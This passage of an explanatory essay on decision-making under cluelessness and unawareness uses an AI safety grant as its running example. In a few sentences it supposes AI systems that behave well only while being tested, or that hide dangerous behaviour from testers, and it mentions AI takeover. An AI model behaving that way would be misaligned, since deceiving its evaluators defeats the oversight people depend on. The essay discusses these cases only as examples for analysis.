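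People can also be partly unaware. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) formally models people who are aware of a coarse description of the world but not of some finer ones. For instance, a donor may have thought of "an AI system takes power" without distinguishing a system that ignores people from one that torments them.

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Roussos brought unawareness to the attention of longtermists, who plan for the far future, the period about which people have probably overlooked the most. The same year, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson published a book on how to reason when one may become aware of new possibilities. One proposal they examine is reverse Bayesianism, according to which people should make room for a new possibility by shrinking their old probabilities in proportion. Someone who gave two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and then gives 0.2 to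 a third she has just thought of, should lower the first two to 0.48 and 0.32.

Steele and Stefánsson accept this rule only in a restricted form, because a new idea can change what the old evidence supports. Suppose the donor gives a safety technique a 0.6 chance of working and a 0.4 chance of failing. Then it occurs to her that an AI system might behave well only while people are testing it. That possibility makes failure more likely relative to success, so she shouldn't keep the old ratio of three to two.

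They also discuss whether people can prepare for discoveries that they can't yet describe. Their example is solar radiation management, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away. An official considering such a scheme should surely expect more surprises than one who is resurfacing a road, even though neither official can list them.

The donor could prepare by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "everything I haven't thought of", and giving it a probability of, say, 30 per cent. Her probabilities would then add up to 1, but she still couldn't divide that 30 per cent among the separate outcomes inside the catch-all. To calculate an expected value, she would also need to know how good those outcomes are on average and how the grant affects them.

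### DiGiovanni's three premises

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, a sequence of essays, argues that unawareness leaves impartial altruists with no justification for preferring any strategy to any other, including doing nothing. In June 2026 he restated the argument in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. It has three premises:

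1. **Normative.** To be justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, a person must in some sense "expect" that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give that act the higher expected value.
2. **Conceptual.** If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no argument for expecting her idealised self to rate the act higher than the other, lower or the same.
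3. **Empirical.** Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

For the normative premise, DiGiovanni requires only that the donor's reasons, taken together, favour one answer over the others. She needn't know what her idealised self would conclude, or calculate anything exactly. For example, if she had just as much reason to think the answer would be +50 as −50, and the same for every other pair of opposite numbers, she should expect zero.

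He divides the conceptual premise into two claims. The first is that people with a coarse understanding shouldn't assign acts exact expected values. The second is that they shouldn't always force themselves to make even a non-numerical "best guess" about which act is better. This second claim is more controversial, since many people who would never write down an exact expected value still think they can tell that one charity does more good than another.

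The conclusion applies only to impartial altruism and other values that give weight to very distant consequences. A person can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, or to look after her family. But DiGiovanni claims that concern for total consequences gives the donor no more reason to fund AI safety than to spend the money on the people she loves.

### Unawareness-inclusive expected value

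An impartial altruist's values apply to complete histories of the world, because she cares about the welfare of everyone who will ever live. She can't picture a complete history, so she works with hypotheses such as "misaligned AI takes over", each of which covers an enormous number of histories. DiGiovanni's exchange with a reader about dice illustrates the problem. A die can come to rest in countless positions on a table, but a gambler can safely ignore nearly all of these differences because he cares only about the number on top. The altruist's hypotheses, however, leave out things she cares about.

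DiGiovanni therefore extends expected value to cover the missing detail. Let each function p in the donor's representor include one plausible way of filling in the values of the hypotheses, including the catch-all. On that function, the expected value of a strategy s is

EVₚ(s) = Σ p(h | s) × vₚ(h),

where h runs over the hypotheses, p(h | s) is the probability of h if she adopts s, and vₚ(h) is the value that this way of filling in the details gives to h. The unawareness-inclusive expected value of the strategy is the whole set of results, one for each function. DiGiovanni compares strategies by the maximality rule.

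The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the donor sorts all futures into "people keep control of AI", "AI takes over" and "everything else". Her grant raises the probability of the first by 0.02, lowers that of the second by 0.03 and raises that of the third by 0.01. The table shows three ways of assigning values to these categories.

| How she fills in the details | People keep control | AI takes over | Everything else | Effect of the grant |
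|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she first imagined | 60 | 0 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Many human rulers are tyrants, and some AI civilisations flourish | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| As at first, but with something terrible that she hasn't thought of | 60 | 0 | −150 | −0.3 |

The second row involves only futures she has thought of in outline, while the third depends on the catch-all. If both belong in her representor, she can't say whether the grant is better than keeping her money.

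DiGiovanni gives two main reasons for including such rows. The possibilities people have thought of put few limits on the ones they haven't, and people search for possibilities in biased ways, for instance by noticing those they find interesting. Dividing the known possibilities more finely helps only a little, because even the finest categories anyone can manage include futures of very different value. He also applies the argument to a model of an AI safety project and finds the project does good on some reasonable estimates and harm on others.

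The donor must compare the strategies function by function, because overlapping ranges don't by themselves make two options incomparable. If two identical worlds each have a value somewhere between −1 and +1, the difference between them is still exactly zero. The catch-all matters only to the extent that the grant affects it. If the grant changed neither the probability of unconceived outcomes nor what they were like, their value would be the same on both sides and cancel out, just as the height of the hill did in Greaves's reply to Feldman. So DiGiovanni also needs the claim that ordinary grants affect things nobody has thought of. This is very plausible over a thousand years, though it is hard to say how large the effect is.

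DiGiovanni treats Bostrom's crucial considerations as one important class of things that people may be unaware of. For example, someone who had never heard of the AI alignment problem might try to speed up the development of superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangers. But even a donor who had found every crucial consideration could be unaware of the particular chains of events that her grant would set off, which might together determine whether it did good.

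Unawareness is also a major source of complex cluelessness, but the two are different. The bednet donor was clueless about arguments she knew, and a person could agree that unawareness calls for something beyond ordinary expected value but still deny that it makes her clueless.

### Whether unknown effects cancel

Many people first reply that nobody knows whether the unconceived effects are good or bad on balance, so they cancel in expectation and the donor can ignore them. DiGiovanni finds versions of this reply in remarks by MacAskill and Nate Soares. Soares writes that if he has no idea what future surprises will look like, and no reason to think they make an event more or less likely, he doesn't change his credence in the event and only expects it to change more later.

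DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects differs from thinking them exactly balanced. He adds that the balance can't last, because discovering a new consequence should change someone's beliefs about the ones that remain undiscovered.

Taken alone, the point about discovery is weaker than it looks. Someone with a coin of unknown bias reasonably has a credence of ½ in heads. If she starts from a flat prior and the first toss lands heads, her credence in heads on the next toss rises to ⅔. She knew beforehand that the first toss would break the symmetry one way or the other, but that didn't make her initial credence wrong.

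The reply works better because actual donors already have some evidence, unlike someone who has yet to toss the coin. Suppose a donor knows of five effects of AI safety work that people overlooked at first, and four of them are harmful. This may mean that the undiscovered effects are mostly harmful too. Or critics may search harder for hidden harms than for hidden benefits, in which case the effects still to be found may be better than those found so far. She has some reason to believe each explanation, and it isn't clear how to weigh them.

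One reader thought this refuted cluelessness, because if discoveries carry information about which way an estimate is biased, the donor should correct the estimate and act on the new one. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions, so the right correction is ambiguous, which is different from a correction of zero. His argument is stronger, at least against those who want the unknown effects to sum to zero. They can't appeal to the principle of indifference without matching stories, and the record of past discoveries is too lopsided and too hard to interpret to show that the effects cancel out.

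A defender of exact credences can still say that the donor should assign some number to the unknown effects, even if it isn't zero. Unawareness sharpens the older dispute about whether such numbers are arbitrary. In the 2021 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill argued that overlooking a finer description of an outcome is no different in kind from not knowing which outcome will occur, since either can change the expected value. DiGiovanni thinks the cases differ because an uncertain person can at least specify the outcomes she is trading off. But it doesn't follow that an unaware person can't put a value on a coarsely described outcome. People do this whenever they decide how much to pay for a surprise holiday, although they have some idea what holidays are like, and the donor has no comparable idea of the unknown effects.

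### Guesses that are slightly better than chance

Lewis's forecasting argument may be another answer to the problem of unawareness. If the donor's guesses about which acts do the most good are even slightly better than chance, she can act on them without having thought of every possible outcome.

DiGiovanni objects that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences are accurate. Such intuitions get weak support from forecasters' success over a year or two. But they may depend on something else, such as which ideas happen to have occurred to people. The mechanisms people have missed may also be quite unlike the ones they know, rather than minor variations that good forecasters can handle. DiGiovanni concludes that it is unclear how to weigh the forecasting evidence against these doubts. He treats any intuition the donor has about that weighing as further evidence with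 the same problem.

Suppose an act will change the long-run future by 300 healthy years in one direction or the other, and the donor guesses that it will be for the better. If the chance that she is right lies anywhere between 0.48 and 0.55, the expected value runs from

0.48 × 300 − 0.52 × 300 = −12 to 0.55 × 300 − 0.45 × 300 = +30,

and maximality permits her to act or not. But if the range went from 0.50 to 0.55, the lowest value would be zero and the act would never be worse than the alternative. So DiGiovanni needs functions on which her guess is worse than a coin toss.

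DiGiovanni has less support for the claim that her guess may be worse than chance than for the claim that it may be worthless. A bias towards interesting hypotheses would make her judgement unreliable, but it would be worse than chance only if the interesting hypotheses favoured the wrong act more often than the right one. This could happen if, for example, people who enjoy technical research thought of many benefits of technical projects and few of the harms, and such projects were usually harmful. DiGiovanni thinks that nobody can rule this out, whereas Lewis would want some positive reason to believe it. Neither has evidence to settle the matter, and this seems to be one of the points on which the objection survives DiGiovanni's reply.

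### Acts that seem obviously better

Some philosophers think we should be more confident in certain comparisons than in any argument against them. DiGiovanni cites Mogensen and Richard Chappell, who would reject the conclusion of such an argument and infer that one of its premises is false.

DiGiovanni replies that nobody can tell by intuition alone that one act has better total consequences than another. Whether it does depends on what the consequences are, so a belief that it does can be no more secure than the beliefs about those consequences. The consequences are far too complicated for an intuition about which act is better to be much evidence.

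A reader challenged this by asking whether murdering his family and friends could be no worse for total welfare than giving to a charity for farmed shrimp. DiGiovanni answered that nothing is obvious about welfare across the whole cosmos, but that the man obviously should not commit the murders, because many other moral norms forbid them. The same reader had described donations to the shrimp charity as robustly beneficial in expectation. Some months later, he was still certain about the murders but no longer knew whether the charity's main work, getting farms to stun shrimp electrically, was good or bad, because it might change how many tiny animals live in the soil.

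It is hard to believe that the murders aren't worse in expectation. But people may be confident of this mostly because they know that murder is wrong, which doesn't require estimating anything about the distant future. The objection may show that DiGiovanni's conclusion is too sweeping, but it is of little use to a donor choosing between funding AI safety and keeping her money, because neither choice seems obviously worse.

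Other readers objected that impartiality doesn't have to involve total consequences. A judge is impartial if she applies the same rules to everyone who comes before her, and she can do that without predicting the long-run effects of her rulings. This is correct, but DiGiovanni is addressing people who choose causes by how much good they expect to result overall. They can't avoid the argument by adopting the judge's standard unless they also change their aim.

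### Whether the argument proves too much

People manage to make ordinary decisions despite being unaware of many things. Richard Ngo objects that the features DiGiovanni appeals to, such as overlooked possibilities and the lack of precise models, are present even in fairly simple problems. If these features don't make people clueless about simple problems, it isn't obvious why they should make people clueless about how to do good impartially.

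DiGiovanni's answer depends on what people know about a given type of problem. They can trust their intuitions when they understand in depth how their acts lead to results and when similar choices have consistently worked before. Someone treating a headache or choosing a present for an old friend has both the understanding and the track record, but someone trying to improve the whole future has neither, because she has no experience of superintelligence or of civilisations that have settled other planets. In his view, people can no longer trust their intuitions once a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details.

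He also claims that altruists have repeatedly overlooked considerations that, once found, reversed whether their projects seemed good or bad, and that they have discovered new scales on which their acts might matter. For example, early efforts to warn people about advanced AI may have encouraged some to build it, and technical progress made people richer but also made factory farming possible. If such discoveries have been common, altruists will probably make more of them.

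This history may be less damaging than it seems. In *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, a reader asked for a case where people's estimates moved from a narrow range on one side of zero to a narrow range on the other after they learned of some consideration. The reader thought the clearest known reversals, such as rescuing Hitler as a child, were cases of simple cluelessness, and guessed that most people who first raised the alarm about AI had always thought it might do harm.

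The distinction matters because someone whose estimate runs from −100 to +150 hasn't made an error if the project turns out badly. Her record would count against her only if her estimates had been wrong more often than she expected. Nobody seems to have compiled such a record, and until someone does, the claim that altruists' conclusions are unusually fragile rests on a few examples that people chose because they were striking. A reliable record would be hard to compile, though, because, as DiGiovanni points out, nobody ever observes the long-run results.

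### The Cluelessness Critiques Competition

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum invited responses to the argument. According to PhilEvents' *CFP* (2026), entrants could challenge a premise, deny that the conclusion followed, or accept the argument and explain what an impartial altruist should do anyway. Entries of about 200 to 5,000 words were due by 14 August. The main prizes were $2,500, $1,500 and $1,000. Macroscopic Ventures, which funded them, offered up to $50,000 more for a decisive critique or an original solution.

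On 29 August, Will Aldred announced in *Results* (2026) that the competition had received 76 essays. The judges gave prizes to essays by Elliott Thornley, Magnus Vinding and the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, merging the second and third prizes into two joint second prizes of $1,500. They did not award the $50,000, which remains on offer, and said the entries hadn't significantly changed their minds.

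That is weak evidence for the argument. The judges were DiGiovanni himself, Mogensen, and Jesse Clifton of Macroscopic Ventures, who has written with DiGiovanni on related questions. They were well qualified to follow technical objections, and their published comments engage closely with the winning entries. But all three had already defended views of this kind, so it would help to hear from other readers before concluding that nobody had found a flaw.

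Several entrants in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) attacked the empirical premise. One of them, Michael Dickens, develops Ngo's objection. Next year's politics will be unprecedented in many ways, yet people accept that superforecasters, the most accurate members of forecasting tournaments, will keep doing well. Dickens argues that anyone who accepts this accepts inference from past cases to unfamiliar ones, and that inference about the far future is weaker but not different in kind.

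DiGiovanni replied in September that he had never claimed a difference in kind, only that the imprecision grows until the comparison becomes arbitrary. This answers Dickens, but it makes more pressing an objection by Buhler, the critic of Mogensen mentioned earlier, who asked how anyone can tell where understanding becomes too coarse to trust a best guess. Buhler thinks that at least in some contrived situations a person can be justified in believing that an act does good impartially. DiGiovanni gives a criterion for the limit, but applying it requires judging which choices are arbitrary, and people on opposite sides of the dispute will judge differently.

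*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of time to think. A person may know all the relevant facts without having worked out everything that follows from them. On this model, she can estimate how much she is likely to have missed and keep deliberating until the risk is small enough. This helps explain oversights that more thought would correct. It fits less well with discoveries such as the existence of other galaxies, because an astronomer without the necessary telescopes would not have found them by thinking longer about what he already knew.

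### Degrees of justification

Vinding accepts much of what DiGiovanni says about unawareness, but he doesn't think it follows that we have no reason to prefer either act when probability functions disagree about which is better. He thinks reasons come in degrees, while maximality has only a few possible verdicts. He imagines a group of beings who will be tortured for life unless someone acts. Across the probability functions, the expected effect of acting ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Maximality permits doing nothing in this case because not every function favors acting.

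He also objects that maximality's verdict can depend on how many years one counts. Suppose an intervention does 10 units of good immediately, and its unforeseen effects may add or subtract up to 1 unit for each year counted. Over nine years, its expected value ranges from +1 to +19, so maximality requires it. Over eleven years, the range is −1 to +21, and maximality no longer requires it, although hardly anything has changed.

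As an illustration, Vinding measures how far an act is better than doing nothing by a number between −1 and 1. If its expected value runs from a low of L, below zero, to a high of H, above zero, its degree of betterness is

D = (L + H) / (H − L).

For the intervention, D is 20/22, or about 0.91, over eleven years and 20/200, or 0.1, over a hundred. The case for it weakens gradually rather than disappearing. For the AI safety grant described at the beginning, whose expected value ranged from −100 to +120, D is 20/220, or about 0.09.

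One of the judges objected that a related formula, which compares two acts by the midpoints of their ranges, can give a different result because of events that neither act affects. Vinding himself gives an example with four probability functions, where the background events are worth −1 on the first two and +1 on the other two, whichever act someone chooses.

| | First function | Second function | Third function | Fourth function | Midpoint of the range |
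|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Act A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Act B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Act A has the higher midpoint without the background, but act B has the higher midpoint once it is added, even though the background doesn't change the difference between the acts on any function. Vinding doubts that this is always a defect, and points out that maximality never ranks the acts in such cases. But the result is odd for a measure of which act does more good, because a donor's ranking of two grants could depend on her beliefs about a distant galaxy that neither grant will affect. Vinding offers his formulas only as simple examples, so the objection doesn't defeat the general idea.

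DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the criticism of maximality. He worries that the ends of the range are so vague that nobody can say whether the possible good is larger than the possible harm. If the donor's range could just as well be −120 to +100, her score would be −0.09 instead of +0.09. So the donor learns little from having degrees when her score is near zero. Vinding replies that the arguments for some strategies, particularly ones that improve people's ability to decide later, are much stronger than the arguments against them, which would keep the score away from zero.

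DiGiovanni's reliance on maximality still lacks a full defence after this exchange. He said in September that he meant only that the balance of reasons doesn't favour any act, not that people have no reasons at all. The torture case is a good argument that the balance can favour an act even when one function doesn't favour it. He can still claim that no real choice about the far future is as lopsided as the torture case, but then his conclusion rests on a judgement about the evidence rather than on maximality.

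### Third options and coin flips

Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, offers the most direct challenge to the conclusion. Take a claim X about which the donor is so clueless that her representor contains a function giving it less than 1 per cent and another giving it more than 99 per cent. She has three options:

- save 100 lives if X is true;
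- save 100 lives if X is false;
- save 1 life for certain.

If X has a probability of 0.005, the bet on X saves half a life in expectation, which is less than the one life the certain option saves. If X has a probability of 0.995, the bet against X does worse than the certain option. So neither bet beats the certain option on every probability function, and by the normative premise she isn't justified in preferring either bet to it. Thornley thinks choosing the certain option would still be wrong, because on every function at least one of the bets does far better. If he is right, the normative premise is false.

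Someone who doesn't share that intuition has to deal with his other argument. Let the donor toss a fair coin and bet on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails. Whatever the probability of X, she saves

½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50 lives

in expectation, which beats 1 on every function. By DiGiovanni's own standard, she is justified in preferring the coin toss to the certain life. So it can't be true in general that nobody is ever justified in preferring one act to another.

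Thornley relies on a mathematical result that holds under certain conditions: if an act isn't best on any function in the representor, some random mixture of the other acts beats it on every function. One condition is that the representor contains all weighted averages of its members. This condition matters in the earlier example of nets, family planning and the child's wish, where the wish was not best on any of the three functions, yet no random mixture of nets and family planning beats it on all three. A mixture would need more than a ⅔ chance of nets to beat the wish on the second function and less than a 0.4 chance to beat it on the third. If the representor includes the averages, the wish is best on some of them. For example, on the average with 80 per cent of the weight on the second function and 20 per cent on the third, nets score −1, family planning −0.4 and the wish 0.

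It is also hard to find real acts that aren't best on any function. Thornley suggested giving $5 to Make-A-Wish, since it seems incredible that more reflection could show this to be better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. Buhler pointed out that the same test would rule out almost any donation. Another reader noticed that the three amounts might be equally good, in which case $5 could still be tied for best. Thornley conceded that his test therefore doesn't rule out acts. He now has to ask whether reflection could show an act to be at least joint best, which he admits is much harder to check.

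Clifton objects to preferring the coin toss at all, because the donor knows that, however the coin lands, she will then have no preference between carrying out the plan and saving the one life. He would like a theory that avoids this, but admits that he has none and that any such theory would probably have drawbacks. Thornley replies that anyone who rejects the preference must give up one of the principles behind it, such as the principle that an act is better if it has the higher expected value on every function. DiGiovanni appears to accept all of these principles. So Thornley has refuted the conclusion as DiGiovanni states it, and nobody has yet shown how to repair it without changing the decision rule.

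Thornley proposes a practical rule: choose an act that is uniquely best on some probability function in the representor. To find such an act, the donor can use the probabilities she would give if forced to name numbers. He remarked that this takes clueless people almost back to maximising expected value, though he later accepted that "almost" might be an overstatement. His rule lets the donor use one function today and another tomorrow, whereas a person with exact credences has to use the same function every time.

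An example from one of the judges shows how little guidance Thornley's rule may give. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best act on one function and a terrible act on another, where the best act is leaving to campaign for a pause. The rule permits both. It gives even less guidance to the AI safety donor who can only fund the research or keep her money, because each option is best on one of her functions and tossing a coin between them can't beat both.

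## Ways to choose when total consequences cannot be compared

Suppose the donor concludes that, judged by total consequences, giving to AI safety research is neither better nor worse than keeping her money. She still has to do one or the other, and she would probably rather not choose on a whim. Philosophers and policy analysts have proposed several methods for choosing, which differ in how much of her original aim they keep.

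### Heuristics that ignore remote effects

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, consider someone deciding whether to get up early. Getting up early might make her more productive, and there is a very slim chance that she will use the time to write a work of philosophy that people study for as long as they have studied Plato's *Republic*. If most of the expected value of her options lies in such remote effects, she can't tell when she ought to get up, and a serious attempt to work it out would take several years, far longer than she has to decide.

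Gathering more evidence would take even longer and would itself have unknown long-run effects. Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't help either, because she can't tell whether the chance that her alarm clock affects civilisation is above or below any sensible threshold.

Thorstad and Mogensen argue that someone who cannot compare total consequences can still choose rationally, because a decision can be rational by virtue of the procedure used to make it. They recommend heuristics, which are simple procedures that ignore much of the available information. One heuristic is tallying, in which a person counts the considerations in favor of each option and picks the option with more of them, without weighing them by importance. Someone who sets her alarm by checking when her first meeting starts also ignores nearly everything her choice will cause, but this is a sensible way to decide when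 to get up.

Simple procedures save effort and are sometimes also more accurate. A complicated rule can fit accidental features of past cases and then do worse on new cases.

The main objection is that we need some reason to trust a heuristic on the problem we face. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* points out that success on local problems isn't enough, since we would still have to explain why it should carry over to the far future. The essayist Brian Tomasik tried to give a reason by imagining an effective altruist in 1800, who might have guessed correctly that world peace, philosophical reflection and wisdom were worth promoting. DiGiovanni replies that these aims did well over two centuries on one planet, where familiar economic and social forces mattered most. They also did well only by certain standards, since someone in 1800 who wanted to save immortal souls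 would have thought the results of modern philosophy disastrous.

Another argument for heuristics is that simple reasoning has fewer places to go wrong. This is a good reason to trust a simple argument more than a complicated one, but not to ignore all the complicated effects at once. If each step of an argument has an 80 per cent chance of being right, a five-step argument has a 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, chance. But a grant may have one effect that takes a single step to predict and a hundred effects that take five. If the simple effect is worth +10, it adds 8 to the expected value. If each of the others is worth something between −10 and +10, together they could add anything from about −330 to +330.

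Thorstad and Mogensen apply heuristics to ordinary decisions, and say that some paralysis may be appropriate when people try to influence the long-term future on a large scale. An AI safety grant is such an attempt. The donor could still adopt a rule of thumb such as "prevent disasters" or "don't speed up a dangerous technology", but these rules conflict if her grant might prevent a disaster and also speed up a dangerous technology.

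### Acts that do well enough

Policy analysts often face problems where the evidence doesn't justify any particular probabilities. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed a method for such problems called Robust Decision Making. Analysts simulate many possible futures and look for a policy that performs reasonably well in most of them. In one study, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. They used 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent the full range, and identified the five assumptions that mattered most to the choice.

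*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines robust satisficing, the decision rule that usually goes with this method. Applied to a representor, it favours the act whose expected value is good enough on the largest share of the probability functions, which reduces the influence of extreme functions. Mogensen had relied on maximality in his argument about Make-A-Wish, but here he and Thorstad object that it lets a single function block a verdict that all the others support.

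One argument for "good enough" over "best" uses an analogy to elections. Suppose the donor's representor has ten functions. Keeping her money is best on four of them, funding one research team is best on three, and funding another team is best on the remaining three. If each function counts as one vote for the best act, keeping the money wins with four votes because the two teams split the other six. If each function instead counts as a vote for every act that is good enough, and both teams are good enough on all six of those functions, each team gets six votes.

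The result depends heavily on what counts as good enough. In the AI example with $30 million to spend, the grant's expected effect compared with keeping the money was +3 billion, 0 or −3 billion lives, depending on the function. If an act is good enough when its expected effect isn't negative, keeping the money passes on all three functions and the grant on only two. If an act has to save at least a billion lives in expectation, the grant passes on one function and keeping the money on none. Some analysts measure regret, meaning how far an act falls short of the best option on each function. If only a small regret is acceptable, each act passes on two functions and they tie. Mogensen and Thorstad advise against defining satisfactory performance by regret, but a donor who uses another measure still needs a way to set the threshold.

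Counting the functions also requires deciding how much weight each one gets. The donor could change the totals by adding two slight variations of her pessimistic function, without learning anything about AI. If she treats the weights as probabilities, she is back to a single estimate. For example, equal weights on credences of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 that a project will succeed give an overall credence of exactly 0.55.

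Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that weights on the members of a representor aren't probabilities. Probabilities apply to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, but on the usual view of imprecise credences, no member of a representor is the correct one. They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is. Even if it works, the donor still has to justify the weights.

Nobody can yet show that the method works over long periods, since analysts developed it only around the turn of the millennium. For AI safety, it may be most useful for its search through many scenarios, which can expose a project that does well only if AI develops in one particular way. This can help the donor discard bad projects even if she never accepts a rule for choosing among the rest.

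### Hedging one project with another

Michael St Jules, who has written about cluelessness for effective altruists, has suggested that donors hedge by combining projects whose possible harms offset each other, instead of looking for one project that is safe on every probability function.

Suppose she is considering funding alignment research, which may speed up AI, and a campaign to slow AI down, which may delay its benefits. The table gives invented values, compared with keeping the money, for different ways of spending her whole budget.

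| Spending | If faster AI does little harm | If faster AI is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| All on research | +3 | −2 |
| All on the campaign | −1 | +4 |
| Half on each | +1 | +1 |

If the effects are proportional to the money, any split that gives between 25 and 67 per cent to research is better on both functions than keeping the money. Under maximality, she is then not allowed to keep the money, although she would be if either project were the only one available. Hedging is attractive because she can get a definite recommendation by considering more options, without a new theory of choice.

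The hedge fails if both projects do harm on some function. The campaign might persuade only the careful developers to slow down, while the research helps the others catch up. If research is worth −2 in that case and the campaign −1, every mixture is harmful, and maximality again permits her to keep the money. A hedge also protects only against harms the donor has thought of, and each project she adds may have unknown effects.

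St Jules has also suggested that altruists could hedge across time by giving people who share their values the means to repair any damage later. DiGiovanni objects that some harms may become irreversible before those people learn how to repair them, and that the attempt to empower them may fail. Both are serious possibilities with AI, since a system that had taken power might prevent anyone from correcting the mistake.

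A donor who hedges should therefore look for pairs of projects in which one directly limits the harm the other might do. For example, she could fund both research on making AI agents more reliable and better isolation for dangerous tests. Giving equal amounts to people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down is less promising, because their good effects may cancel along with the bad.

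### Keeping options open

Perhaps the donor should put off the decision, since people in the future may know more than she does. In the meantime, she could save her money, fund research or help wiser people gain influence. Bostrom recommended further analysis and building humanity's capacity to deliberate, and many longtermists still give similar advice.

DiGiovanni thinks it is also uncertain whether this work does more good than harm. He distinguishes strategies with a large footprint, such as building a movement or trying to influence how companies develop AI, from strategies with a small one, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively.

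Large-footprint strategies rely on the idea that the future will probably go better if more of the powerful people in it have good values. DiGiovanni accepts that this is intuitive but thinks "power" is too broad a category to guide decisions. It may include access to advanced AI, influence over governments, bargaining strength or the ability to lock in one's values permanently, and gaining one of these may mean losing another. Helping the United States win a race for advanced AI might strengthen liberal democratic values, but it might also make the winner more likely to build a system nobody can control.

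He also shows how a strategy can backfire even if it usually works as intended. Suppose a programme shifts 10 percentage points of probability from a future run by uncontrolled AI to one run by benevolent people, but also shifts 1 point from uncontrolled AI to malevolent rulers. The benevolent future is the best of the three and the malevolent one the worst. With invented values, if benevolent people would be only 1 unit better than uncontrolled AI, while malevolent rulers would be 20 units worse, the programme's expected effect is

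0.10 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = −0.1.

If benevolent people would be 100 units better, the effect is +9.8. The donor can know how the three futures rank, and that the programme is ten times more likely to help than to hurt, without knowing whether its expected effect is good.

DiGiovanni argues that side effects matter for saving and research too, even though these options look safer. Other donors might copy a donor's decision to save, and so miss a chance to fund something valuable that can't wait. Research might draw her attention to a bad project that she would otherwise never have tried. A better-informed donor will usually make better choices by her own standards, and in the earlier bednet calculation, where research had no side effects, a year of it was worth 65 healthy years for each child she could save. If side effects are worth anything from −100 to +100 healthy years, the total value of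 the research runs from −35 to +165, and maximality permits her to skip it.

DiGiovanni acknowledges that these worries may sound like nitpicking, but says they seem so only because people give too much weight to the effects they intend. The objection is convincing for movements and political influence, where people have plausible accounts of serious harm. It is less convincing for a study that the donor keeps to herself. She can describe how the study would improve her decision, whereas for it to do harm, she would have to use what she learns in a way that makes things worse. DiGiovanni is right that this could happen, but someone who gives it much weight will find it hard to justify learning anything.

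Waiting may be a bigger problem with AI. If powerful systems arrive in five years, money the donor releases in ten can't help make them safe. She could set a deadline for deciding and fund research into questions that can be answered soon, such as whether a technique removes dangerous behaviour or only hides it from testers.

### The wager

Many people respond to cluelessness with a wager. If total consequences don't favour any act, the donor makes no mistake on that score by funding the project that seemed best. If they do favour some act, she has a chance of picking it by following her best guess. So she should carry on as though total consequences can guide her choice.

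This would be a good argument if cluelessness meant that her acts had an expected value of zero. Suppose she has a credence of 0.1 that her best guess is legitimate, in which case the grant is worth +100. If the alternative were that the grant is worth nothing, its overall expected value would be

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = +10.

DiGiovanni replies that an indeterminate value differs from zero. If the grant could be worth anything from −50 to +50 in the clueless case, the total runs from

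0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = +55,

and the small chance that her guess is legitimate doesn't break the deadlock.

A reader who discussed this with him answered that no other act ranks higher, so she might as well do what she was already going to do. This shows that she is permitted to fund the grant. But the same reasoning also allows her to spend the money on her family, so the wager doesn't give her a reason to fund the grant unless her original judgement still carries some weight. Another participant pressed this point, because the argument for cluelessness casts doubt on the reasoning that led her to prefer the grant.

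The wager also works only if the donor has nothing to lose by making the grant should she turn out to be clueless. If the grant would use up money she has promised to a sick relative, she definitely loses something either way.

So the wager works best for someone who cares only about total consequences and already has a best guess. She can fund the AI safety project without doing anything forbidden. If she admits she is doing so for lack of a better idea, she may also be more willing to change course when she finds one.

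### Bracketing

People often feel that a donor should help the children she can see how to help, and set aside the remote effects that leave her clueless. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into a theory of choice, on which not knowing how an act affects some people doesn't cancel the reason to help others. The theory isn't meant as an easier way to find the act with the highest total expected value.

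To define bracketing, they start with locations of value, which are the places where good or bad things can happen. Each location could be a person, or a small region of space and time. The preferred version, top-down bracketing, then compares two acts as follows:

1. Find every set of locations for which the donor isn't clueless about which act produces more expected value in total. Each of these is a bracket-set.
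2. Keep the bracket-sets that no larger bracket-set contains. These are the maximal ones.
3. Rank one act above the other if it has the higher expected value on every maximal bracket-set.

In symbols, A ranks above B if

EVₚ(A, S) > EVₚ(B, S)

for every maximal bracket-set S and every function p in the representor, where EVₚ(A, S) counts only the value at the locations in S.

#### Bednets and an AI grant

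Suppose a donor can spend a million dollars on bednets that save 200 children, or on an AI grant that changes the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive. The donor has three probability functions. On the optimistic one, the grant saves an expected 2,400 of the 8 billion people now living. On the neutral one it makes no difference, and on the pessimistic one it causes an expected 2,400 deaths. All these numbers are invented. The table shows the effect of the grant minus the effect of the nets.

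| People counted | Optimistic | Neutral | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 children | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Everyone else now alive | +2,400 | 0 | −2,400 |
| Everyone now alive | +2,200 | −200 | −2,600 |

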